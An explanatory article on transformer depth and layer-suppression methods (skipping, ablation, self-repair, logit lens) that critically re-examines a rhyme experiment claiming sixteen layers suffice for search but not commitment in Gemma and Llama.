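# How many layers a transformer needs to search and to decide: evidence from layer suppression

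## What layers do, and what search and commitment mean

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, once for each new word. Meta's small model Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 2B has 26 and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. The number of layers, or depth, limits how much step-by-step work a model can do before it has to write something down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) argues that this limit matters for AI safety because people can monitor a model's written reasoning more easily than its internal computation.

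Some of the unwritten work is finding candidate answers (search) and settling on one (commitment). Whether either needs a minimum number of layers is an open question in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) hypothesized that search fits within sixteen layers and commitment needs more.

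### What one layer does

Language models read and produce tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special characters such as line breaks. In a rhyming couplet from *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), the model receives the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", then a comma and a line break. A good second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token.

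At every token's position the network holds a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Llama 3.2 1B). The vector starts out as a stored code for the token, its embedding. Each layer then adds two things to it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$. In these models, attention brings in information only from earlier positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms what is already at the position. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) write the layer as two updates, with attention first, so the MLP works on a vector that already includes attention's addition. Layers are numbered from 0, so L22 is the twenty-third layer.

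Unrolling the equation gives

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{l-1} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

so the vector entering any layer is the embedding plus everything the layers below have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: all layers communicate through it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. This is why a trained network still runs with a layer taken out. The later layers receive the sum with one contribution missing, and they respond to that altered sum as best their fixed weights allow.

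After the last layer, an output head turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the present one, because nothing moves information between positions. After "the" it would produce whatever commonly follows "the", and "fright" could not affect the prediction. A network that rhymes better than chance on couplets like this one therefore needs at least one layer.

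### Why depth limits the number of successive steps

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. This can be worked out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The second step needs "Texas" in the residual stream, so it has to come after the first. A network might instead have stored the whole question with its answer as a single fact, in which case one step is enough. No layer runs twice in a pass, so a stack of $L$ layers allows about $L$ steps in a row.

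A layer is not an indivisible step, so the number of layers only roughly measures how much a network can compute in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, along the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3 1B, they calculate an upper bound of $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to the bound. Longer texts and wider vectors let a network do much more computation in parallel but hardly any more in sequence, so a standard transformer needs more layers to do substantially more sequential computation.

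The same restriction applies across positions. The attention part of layer $l$ reads $h_l$ at earlier positions, so it gets only what the layers below $l$ have added there. Information can move forward through the text and up through the stack, but not down. If L20 adds a representation of "night" at the line break, the positions of the second line can read it only from L21 onwards. Few layers can therefore use a plan that forms late in the stack.

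Writing a token gets around this. Once the model has output "dawn", the word's embedding enters the first layer at a new position, and every layer can use it in the next pass. In a standard transformer, this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. It carries little information, because one token from the vocabulary stands in for a vector of thousands of numbers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, discuss newer designs, such as the full-bandwidth transformer, that also feed internal vectors back. In these designs, the number of layers no longer limits how many steps in a row the model can take without writing them down.

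### Searching for a rhyme, settling on it, writing towards it

Search is computation that brings up or compares candidate answers or future steps before the network settles on one. For the couplet, an early layer might extract the ending sound of "fright", a later layer might bring up words with that sound, such as "night", "light", "sight" and "might", and a still later layer might strengthen those that suit a line about fear. The network doesn't have to try the words one at a time, because the residual stream is a sum and can hold traces of several candidates at once.

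Commitment is the point after which the choice among candidates no longer changes and the later layers only carry it to the output. If "light" is ahead after L12, and "night" overtakes it at L15 and stays ahead, commitment comes no earlier than L15. A candidate can lead before the choice is settled, so to test for commitment, an experimenter has to intervene against the leading candidate in the later layers and see whether the choice changes.

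Jacopin calls the full pattern prolepsis. The network commits early, certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention part) sustain the choice, and no later layer corrects it even when it is wrong. Jacopin also raises the possibility that a clear lead survives to the output without any component dedicated to preserving it, because layers add to a sum and a strong direction in a sum tends to persist. Commitment would then hardly be a separate job, and it would be odd to ask how many layers it needs.

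The description so far leaves open at what point in the text search and commitment happen. Lindsey and colleagues contrast planning with pure improvisation. An improvising model writes "and hoped that dawn would end the" one plausible word at a time, and looks for a rhyme only in the last pass, when the rhyme word is due. By then it may have written "and hoped that someone else would bring the", which leaves no very good rhyme for "fright". A planning model has "night" available before it starts the second line, and writes "dawn" partly because "night" is coming.

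Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, split this into two conditions. Forward planning means that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to output that word. Backward planning means that the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it. In their example, a sentence stating the capital of Texas, a representation of "Austin" may be present at "Texas" and cause "Austin" to appear two words later, but it probably doesn't affect the "is" in between, which is predictable without knowing the capital. In the couplet, forward planning would be a "night" representation at the line break that later produces "night". Writing towards the rhyme also requires that swapping the representation for "light" would change "dawn" or the words around it.

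A planning site is a token position, ahead of the word it concerns, where changing the model's internal state changes that later word. Ma and Rui define it more narrowly, as a combination of position and layer, and distinguish it from the weaker notion of a state from which an outside observer can decode the coming rhyme, whether or not the model uses that information. The site's distance from the word also matters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) treats the identity of the site as a separate claim, because an intervention that works only right before the rhyme word is also consistent with improvisation. Jacopin's first version called that last position the "planning site", and the revised version calls it the "commitment site".

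Minimum depth is the smallest number of layers with which any network can do a given task. One trained model that succeeds with 26 layers therefore shows only that the minimum is 26 or less. The definition also needs a limit on network size because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, an exponentially large lookup table can replace almost any amount of depth. For example, a single very wide layer could in principle store a rhyme for every word in the dictionary without processing sounds at all. Even if a network that can do the task exists, training may never find it.

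### Three ways of looking inside

The logit lens applies the output head to the residual stream partway up the stack, skipping the remaining layers. nostalgebraist (2020) introduced it in *interpreting GPT*, observing that the intermediate vectors often yield sensible guesses at the next token. This is plausibly because each layer only adds to the stream, so the vectors tend to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. But different layers may represent the same feature differently, and then the output head misreads it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this problem representational drift. The lens could also miss a planned rhyme. At the line break, the output head predicts the next token, "and", so the stream could hold a plan for a word eight tokens later in a form that the lens does not show. Even when a word does appear in the lens,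 that does not prove that later layers use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular internal state. In the procedure Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers run the model on one prompt and save its internal states, then run it on a similar prompt while overwriting a chosen state with the saved one, and see how the output changes. For the couplet, the other prompt could end in "fear". If copying the state at the line break after L20 from the "fear" run into the "fright" run makes the second line end in "near", then that state carries the rhyme. Copying a state from a different prompt into a working run shows what the behaviour needs, while copying a state from a working run into a corrupted one shows what is enough to restore it. These tests can give different results. If either of two components is enough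 to produce the rhyme, corrupting only one changes nothing, so each appears unnecessary when tested alone. Heimersheim and Nanda add that researchers usually don't claim to have found the smallest sufficient set of components with such experiments.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) works at a finer grain. Single neurons in an MLP tend to respond to many unrelated things, so in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train an auxiliary model to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any given token. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular word. Researchers can then suppress a "night" feature, inject a "light" feature and see how the model's output changes. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its layer number therefore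 indicates where it reads, and turning it up may alter many layers at once. The CLT also reproduces the MLPs' outputs imperfectly, and it doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens.

### How many layers, which layers, which position

Imagine two networks that both complete the couplet with "night", one with ten layers and one with two.

| Step | Ten-layer network | Two-layer network |
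|---|---|---|
| Extract the sound of "fright" | L2, at "fright" | L0, at "fright" |
| Bring up "night" | L7, at the line break | L1, at "the" |
| Carry "night" to the last position | L9, at "the" | not needed |

Removing L7 from the ten-layer network destroys the rhyme, which shows that this network relies on L7. It doesn't mean that rhyming takes eight layers, since the two-layer network can also rhyme. Knowing only that two layers are enough, nobody could have predicted that the ten-layer network would use L2, L7 and L9. A harmless removal doesn't show that a layer is unused, either. If L8 duplicated L7's work, removing L7 would leave the rhyme intact even though L7 normally supplies it.

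Position is also separate from layer. Removing L7 at every position at once does not show that its contribution at the line break was the one that mattered. Patching only the line break, somewhere between L7 and L9, would show that. But a third network could plan at the same line break in L3, or in L30 if it were much deeper.

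## How layers are suppressed and what the result can show

In the ten-layer network above, removing L7 destroyed the rhyme. In a real network, the meaning of such a result depends on how the experimenter removed the layer, what replaced it, and what else broke. Experimenters usually don't retrain the network after removing a layer, so the remaining layers keep the weights they learned when every layer was present.

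### Skipping a layer

Csordás and colleagues skip a layer in four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the intact network, and record the vector $h_l$ entering each layer and the output probabilities.
2. Run the same prompt again, but at the chosen layer $s$ set $h_{s+1} := h_s$. The next layer then receives exactly what layer $s$ received.
3. Let the later layers run on the altered stream, and record their new vectors $\bar{h}_l$.
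4. Compare the output probabilities of the two runs, and compare what each later layer $l$ added to the stream:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar{h}_{l+1}-\bar{h}_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

This ratio is 0 if layer $l$ adds the same vector as before, and 1 if the change is as large as its original contribution. Csordás and colleagues take the maximum over tokens and prompts, because a later layer might only rarely use what layer $s$ adds.

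To skip the block from layer $a$ to layer $b$, the experimenter sets $h_{b+1} := h_a$. Testing a behaviour such as rhyming requires skipping the block in every pass while the model writes, as Jacopin did with Gemma 2 2B. An odd word early in the line changes the context for every word after it, so a missing rhyme may come from a bad start to the line rather than a failure to find rhymes.

Csordás and colleagues also test where in the text a layer matters. They pick a random position, skip the layer only up to that position, and measure the effect only on later positions. In the couplet, this could mean skipping L7 up to and including the line break, then running all the layers for the second line. If the rhyme disappears, L7 contributed to it before the second line began. If the rhyme survives, but skipping L7 everywhere destroys it, L7 probably contributes during the second line.

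Some networks fill in gaps using the context on both sides, so they have no "later" positions. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) study protein models of this kind in *From Words to Amino Acids*. They hide 15% of the amino acids, skip a layer at a random subset of positions, and measure the effect at the hidden positions where they did not skip it.

These procedures don't distinguish direct from indirect effects. If L9 behaves differently after L7 is removed, the change may have come through L8. To find direct connections, Csordás and colleagues subtract one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer without letting the change affect the layers in between.

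### What goes in the layer's place

Skipping a layer replaces its contribution with zeros. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare this with several alternatives (ablation is the general term for disabling a component):

| Method | What replaces the contribution |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | The average contribution over many inputs |
| Resample | The contribution on another input, drawn at random |
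| Counterfactual | The contribution on a matched input without the relevant information |
| Optimal | The constant vector that does the least damage to the network's predictions |

For the couplet, the matched input could again be the line ending in "fear".

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about this input. Spoofing is the insertion of a wrong or incoherent signal, which later layers process as if it were real. Replacing the component's contribution with any fixed vector deletes all of its information about the input, so if one fixed vector does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

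They measured this in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For the median attention head or MLP, replacing the output with the optimal constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from spoofing. Skipping a layer zeroes all its heads and its MLP at once, and there is no obvious reason to expect less spoofing from that.

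Zero is a poor stand-in for "no information" because components rarely average zero. As *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out, a network may come to rely on a layer's average output as a constant offset. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put numbers on this for neurons in models that judge statements true or false. Their scale runs from $+1$, the neuron's value on the original statement, to $-1$, its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ is the second value minus the first, then setting the neuron to $v$ gives a dose of

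$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on a true statement and 8 on its false partner. Then $m = 9$ and $\Delta = -2$, so setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -9$. The later layers receive a "false" signal nine times as strong as the one from an actual false statement. Setting this neuron to the mean instead would have given a $\lambda$ near 0, but when a pair's two values are close together, even the mean can give a large $\lambda$.

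Csordás and colleagues use averages more drastically, overwriting the entire residual stream at one token and one layer with an average stream. This removes the embedding and everything the lower layers added there, so the test shows the layer after which the network no longer uses information stored at that token, but it doesn't isolate any single layer's contribution.

### The logit lens as an extreme case

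Write $F_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds, and Norm for the normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the output head $W_U$ reads it. The scores of a network with $L$ layers are then

$$\text{Norm}\Big[h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big]\,W_U$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions* shows that setting every $F_k$ in the sum to zero leaves $\text{Norm}[h_l]\,W_U$, which is the logit lens. Reading the stream with the lens after L14 is therefore the same as skipping L15 and every layer above it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) uses this equivalence to build a lens for a chess network whose layers normalise the stream after each addition. The lens zeroes the outputs of all later attention parts and MLPs but keeps the normalisations.

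A lens reading is thus the output of a shorter network. If "night" ranks first after L14, fifteen layers with these weights are enough to produce that word on that prompt. But if the right word ranks first at a different layer on each prompt, none of these shorter networks does the whole task.

### What follows for minimum depth

Suppose a 26-layer model rhymes as well with four layers skipped as it does with all of them. Then 22 layers are enough for the task, so the minimum depth is at most 22. This holds even if the four skipped layers contribute to rhyming in the intact network.

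If the rhymes disappear instead, the trained network needed those four layers, or at least something better than zeros in their place. The minimum depth needed to rhyme could still be 22 layers, or 5. Training adjusted the other 22 layers to work alongside the four and never required them to work without those four. A model trained with 22 layers from the start might have divided the work differently.

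Retraining the shortened network, which researchers call healing, lets the remaining layers adjust. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) healed networks after removing layers in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. With a quarter of the layers gone, the choice of layers hardly mattered after healing, and even a random choice was competitive. With half gone, a careful choice scored 42.2 and a random one 20.5, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. So at least for small cuts, much of the difference between "important" and "unimportant" layers comes from the mismatch that a sudden removal creates. A healed network that succeeds shows that its remaining layers are enough, but one that fails doesn't show that more are needed, since longer training, or training from scratch, might have succeeded.

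### A worked example with a backup layer

A hypothetical small network chooses between "night" and "light". Layer L1 adds 1 to the score of "light", and L2 adds 3 to the score of "night". L3 is a backup that adds 3 to the score of "night" only if "night" is not already ahead.

| Layers skipped | "light" | "night" | Lead of "night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| L1 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| L2 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
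| L3 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| L2 and L3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Skipping L2 alone doesn't change the answer, because L3 compensates. Skipping L3 alone doesn't change it either, because L2 has already done the necessary computation. Skipping both changes the answer to "light". An experimenter who skips one layer at a time would conclude that neither layer matters to the choice, and could not tell that only L2 contributes to it in the intact network. Each single skip shows only that the network can spare that layer when the other is present.

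If L3 instead always adds 3, the intact lead is 5, skipping either layer cuts it to 2, and skipping both still gives −1. The winning word changes in the same cases as before, but each single skip now reduces the lead, which experimenters would miss if they counted only right and wrong answers.

The experimenter has to skip L3 twice to expose the conditional backup, once with L2 present and once with L2 already removed. The first skip changes the lead by 0 and the second by 3. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a search method that ranks components by how much each one's effect grows when a given set of other components is removed. It also proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical single-component measurements in the intact network, including the effect of removing each one alone.

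The main test case is the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name. Removing all three changes the right name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. These results are for individual heads, but skipping a layer removes all of its heads, so the same problem can arise.

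### Self-repair in trained networks

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when one layer's output is removed, other layers compensate. In Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer DeepMind model, they ran 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer's attention part or MLP with outputs from other prompts. For each layer they compared two quantities. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the top word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls after the replacement, when the outputs of all later layers can change in response.

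In most layers, the total effect was the smaller of the two, although one would expect it to be larger because a removal can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers removed the attention output at layer 18, for example, attention at layer 20 contributed more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and they warn against taking a weak ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant.

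*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) also found self-repair on ordinary text when removing single attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, so no fixed correction factor could account for it. It sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

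Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before the output head, the network divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing an attention head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length most, or freezing the divisor at its value from the intact run.

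Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly cancel earlier contributions. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. When they changed the main "true or false" neurons in steps, 68 of 81 downstream components responded roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switched on only after a loss would contribute nothing extra at first and then rise. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights, which already opposed the main signal in the intact model and opposed it less as it weakened. Lines fitted to the responses at three steps predicted the responses at the steps in between with a median error of 9% of the response range.

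On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Both tasks are narrow, and the true-or-false test covered only components whose weights point to words for truth and falsity. Rushing and Nanda, however, have evidence that some backups can do the missing work. The backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names on other kinds of text, and they start doing so on the "Mary and John" task when given the stream that the main heads normally read. Both accounts could be right if the main heads' output holds back capable later heads in proportion to its strength.

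The difference matters for minimum depth because a true backup is a second way of doing the job, so the network could perhaps do without one of the two. A counterweight could not produce the answer by itself and only makes the loss look smaller.

### Telling a lost ability from general damage

Suppose skipping four layers cuts a model's rate of rhymes from 80% to zero. Before concluding that these layers handle rhyme, an experimenter needs to know how the model performs on other tasks without them, because a model that can no longer form sentences will not rhyme either.

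Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, is a first check. A model with a perplexity of 12 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. If skipping the four layers raises perplexity from 12 to 13, the loss of rhyme is fairly selective. If perplexity rises to 300, the model has become much worse at predicting text in general, and we can learn hardly anything about rhyming from the missing rhymes.

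The model should also do an unrelated task with the same layers skipped. This task should be about as hard as rhyming, since an easy one could survive damage that destroys a hard one. A single control task can mislead, because layers matter to different tasks in no obvious pattern. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing layer 14 of OLMo, an open 32-layer model, reduced accuracy by about 41% on one set of mathematics problems and about 1% on a set of programming tasks. To compare tasks with different chance levels, they measure accuracy above chance:

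$$\text{relevance} = 1 - \frac{\max(\text{accuracy with the layer skipped} - \text{chance},\ 0)}{\text{full accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

On a test with four options, a fall in accuracy from 75% to 50% gives a relevance of 0.5, because the model loses half of its advantage over guessing. A negative value means the model did better without the layer.

The remaining control is to skip other blocks of the same size. If skipping any four layers destroys the rhyme, the four first chosen are not special. The blocks should match in more than size, because removing the first layer, for example, is often far more disruptive than removing the others. Gong and colleagues used a stricter match. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the real set in damage to the task, change in the output and position in the stack. They then tested how well removing each set exposed the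 known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The real set scored about 0.94 and the matched sets averaged 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed rather than on how much their removal disrupted the network.

### Why a small change can be an important one

Testing every layer this way is slow, so many researchers instead score each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between the vector entering it and the vector leaving it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores near 0 and counts as unimportant.

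This score is flawed because later layers can amplify a small change. Suppose the stream is $(10, 0)$, and a layer changes it to $(10, 0.1)$, where a positive second number stands for "night" and a negative one for "light". The cosine similarity is 0.99995, so the layer scores 0.00005. If a later layer multiplies the second number by 1,000, the choice of word depends on that small addition. Hinostroza and colleagues prove an extreme case. For any set of distinct inputs and any score above zero, however small, there is a transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score, and which answers every input correctly with that layer and incorrectly without it.

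They then removed each layer except the first and last two, one at a time, from three trained models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measured performance on ten datasets. The score and the change in performance correlated at −0.46, −0.23 and −0.15 respectively, where −1 would mean larger scores perfectly predicted larger losses. Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low score, yet removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66%.

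Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Exact rank is a strict measure, since a random ranking of 28 layers would miss it 96.4% of the time. It is more informative that 53.6% of cases were substantial errors by their criterion. The score remains popular because it rates all layers in one pass over the data, while direct testing takes one pass per layer. For removing a quarter of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the score took about 9 minutes and direct testing took 4.6 hours.

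## The rhyme experiment behind the sixteen-layer hypothesis

The sixteen-layer hypothesis is based on two small models. Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, rhymes fairly often when the prompt encourages it, while Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16, rhymes less reliably. In April 2026, Jacopin skipped blocks of layers in Gemma and compared the predictions that the two models form at successive layers. Jacopin concluded that Llama finds rhyme words but has too few layers to keep one through to the output. A July revision presented this as a hypothesis instead of a conclusion.

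Both are base models, which simply continue a text. Gemma never rhymed when the prompt was a single line, but 78% of completions rhymed when the prompt first showed a couplet on a different rhyme. In one such prompt, the first two lines end in "night" and "light", the third ends in "about", and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Continuing with "out" would complete the rhyme.

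### Skipping layers in Gemma

Jacopin counted rhymes in ten couplets under each of four conditions. The column for the layers left is our addition.

| Layers skipped | Layers left | Rhymes in 10 couplets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 2 |
| L5–L9 | 21 | 7 |
| L24–L25 | 24 | 8 |
| L22–L25 | 22 | 0 |

Jacopin infers three competing computations: predicting the format of the text in L5–L9, planning the rhyme in L10–L22, and refining the output in L24–L25. On this account, the intact model rarely rhymes here because its format predictions override the rhyme, and removing either L5–L9 or L24–L25 allows it to rhyme. Removing L22–L25 prevents the rhyme because the model needs those layers to commit to it.

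The paper calls this division preliminary, since it has no results for skipping L10–L16 or L17–L21 alone. Most of the supposed planning stage is therefore untested. L23 doesn't belong to any of the three stages, although it is one of the layers whose removal seems to matter most.

There is also no run that skips L22 and L23 but keeps L24 and L25. Gemma rhymed well without L24 and L25, then fell from eight rhymes to none when L22 and L23 were skipped too. That fall shows the effect of removing L22 and L23 from a network that already lacks the last two layers. With L24 and L25 in place, the result could be different, just as L3 could make up for the loss of L2 in the earlier worked example.

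L22–L25 are also the last four layers, so skipping them amounts to generating the whole line with the logit lens after L21. Skipping L24–L25 likewise amounts to using the lens after L23. The last two rows of the table therefore compare networks made of Gemma's lowest 22 and lowest 24 layers, and only the 24-layer network produces a rhyme.

Jacopin explains the result by proposing that Gemma needs L22 and L23 to commit to a choice. But the choice might already exist after L21 in a form that the output head can't read until L22 or L23 converts it. Alternatively, the 22-layer network might be unable to write a sensible line at all, with or without a rhyme. Perplexity or a control task could have ruled this out, but Jacopin reports neither. The follow-up paper, *Planning or Improvisation?*, used a simple check on lines written under a different intervention, counting how many repeated a word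 three or more times and measuring how varied the words were. Running the same check on the ten couplets written without L22–L25 would help.

### What ten couplets can show

Jacopin gives a 95% confidence interval for the 0% rate that extends up to 26%, so it includes the intact model's rate of 20%. Fisher's exact test compares the two rates more precisely by giving the probability, p, of a difference at least this large if both conditions had the same true rate of rhyming. We calculated the values below ourselves, treating all the runs as independent.

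| Conditions compared | Rhymes out of 10 | p |
|---|---|---|
| L22–L25 skipped, none skipped | 0 and 2 | 0.47 |
| L22–L25 skipped, L24–L25 skipped | 0 and 8 | 0.0007 |
| L22–L25 skipped, L5–L9 skipped | 0 and 7 | 0.003 |
| None skipped, L5–L9 skipped | 2 and 7 | 0.07 |
| None skipped, L24–L25 skipped | 2 and 8 | 0.02 |

The obvious comparison, between the intact model and the model without L22–L25, is therefore far from significant. The strong result comes from comparing two shortened models. If each condition used the same ten couplets, the runs are not independent and a paired test is more suitable. That test gives p = 0.5 for zero against two and p = 0.008 for zero against eight, so the conclusion stays the same. The benefit of removing L24–L25 is less certain, because its p-value of 0.02 would miss the usual threshold after correcting for five comparisons.

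The intact model produced only two rhymes in ten couplets, which is puzzling given the 78% rate on primed prompts. If every couplet had a 78% chance of rhyming, ten couplets would yield two rhymes or fewer about once in 6,000 tries. So the suppression runs probably used harder prompts, or differed in some other way that made rhyming less likely. Jacopin's only comment on the intact model's row is that format prediction dominates.

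The sevens and eights are close to the normal primed rate, so skipping L5–L9 or L24–L25 may only have removed an obstacle that these particular prompts created. We can't tell whether the same layers reduce rhyming whenever Gemma writes verse. Repeating the experiment on the primed prompts would answer this. It would also fix the weakest comparison in the table, because the intact model would start from about eight rhymes in ten, and a fall from eight to zero is significant even with so few couplets.

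### Twenty-one layers rhyme and twenty-two do not

If we take all four counts in the table at face value, rhyming depends on which layers are missing rather than how many remain. The network with the fewest layers left, 21, still rhymes in seven couplets out of ten, while a network with 22 never rhymes.

The table gives an upper limit on the minimum depth, since 21 layers are enough to rhyme at that rate. The 22-layer network's failure doesn't establish a lower limit, because its layers were never trained to work without the other four.

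None of the rows tests the sixteen-layer boundary either, because the shortest network in the experiment has 21 layers. The number sixteen comes entirely from Llama, and cutting Gemma to sixteen layers without healing it would not settle the question.

### Where the number sixteen comes from

Jacopin applied the logit lens to both models. In Gemma, rhyme words appear at L14 and remain visible through L25, the last layer. In Llama, they appear at L11–L14 and are gone by L15, also the last layer. Jacopin infers that both models search but only Gemma commits, and therefore that search fits within sixteen layers but commitment takes more.

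Three further observations support this in the paper:

- Llama seems to have what it needs for the search. Injecting a CLT feature for the word "that" just before the end of a line raises the word's probability to 77.7%.
- The CLT features are distributed differently. Jacopin puts 48.5% of Gemma's in the first two layers and 38% in the last two, but 82% of Llama's in L15 alone. A choice that first takes shape in the last layer has no later layers to sustain it.
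- An intervention on rhyme features changes attention more in Llama than in Gemma, but spreads the change over many heads. Jacopin suggests that a signal scattered like this may not hold a decision together.

In March 2026, the documentation of candle-mi, Jacopin's software for these experiments, made the stronger claim that Llama lacks the commitment circuit that maintains the rhyme signal through the final layers. The paper's first version stated just as firmly that the boundary is depth, not parameter count. The revised version calls the boundary a hypothesis and recommends testing it on families of models that share their training but differ in depth.

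The revision was right, because the lens comparison mostly restates the difference in behaviour that the layer count was supposed to explain. After the last layer, the lens reading is the model's output, so "gone by L15" means that Llama ended up giving rhyme words little probability, and "remain through L25" means that Gemma gave them much more. The comparison adds only that rhyme words were among Llama's top predictions a few layers earlier, and a word can be among the top predictions at several layers without ever ranking first.

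Llama also loses the rhyme words in one step, between L14 and L15. In Gemma, removing the last two layers appeared to bring rhymes back. Perhaps Llama's last layer pushes rhyme words down in the same way, and fifteen layers would have been enough to produce them. Jacopin skipped layers only in Gemma, but skipping L15 in Llama would test this idea in minutes. If Llama rhymed more often without L15, lack of depth could not explain its failures.

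The claim about the features' location is hard to check. The paper's appendix lists all 28 Llama features that it assigns to rhyming words, and only three are at L15, so the 82% must describe some other set. Jacopin's search method also favours late layers, because it picks features whose output vectors resemble the embeddings of particular words. Features that directly push a word towards the output are the most likely to fit that description.

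### Llama does rhyme

A later version of the candle-mi documentation reports a test of Llama on fifteen couplets. With no intervention, Llama completed nine of them with the intended rhyme word. Sixteen layers were enough for those nine.

Llama does much worse on other prompts. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin used prompts whose third line starts a new couplet, so the model must rhyme with a sound that has appeared only once. Llama rhymed in 0–8% of lines on these prompts, and Gemma in 20–42%. Gemma is clearly better at rhyming, but a difference in how often two models rhyme is a weaker finding than a threshold below which commitment is impossible.

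Real commitment may require settling on a word early and keeping to it, and Llama may only reach its rhymes by chance. But Jacopin's suppression table also counts only rhymes, so by this stricter definition it would not measure commitment in Gemma either.

The same candle-mi documentation describes an attempt to give Llama more depth. The software ran L8–L15 twice over the prompt, which makes 24 layer passes instead of 16, and between the two runs it injected a vector pointing towards the rhyme. Llama then rhymed in eleven couplets instead of nine, with new successes on "fire" and "strange". Running only L14–L15 twice, both over the prompt and while Llama wrote the line, produced no new rhymes.

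This seems to fit the hypothesis, but a gain of two couplets out of fifteen is well within chance, and candle-mi's earlier notes show that eleven was the best result among 28 settings. The injected vector could also have caused the improvement without the extra passes. But the failures are only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because Llama was never trained with repeated layers and may be unable to use them.

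### Depth is one difference among many

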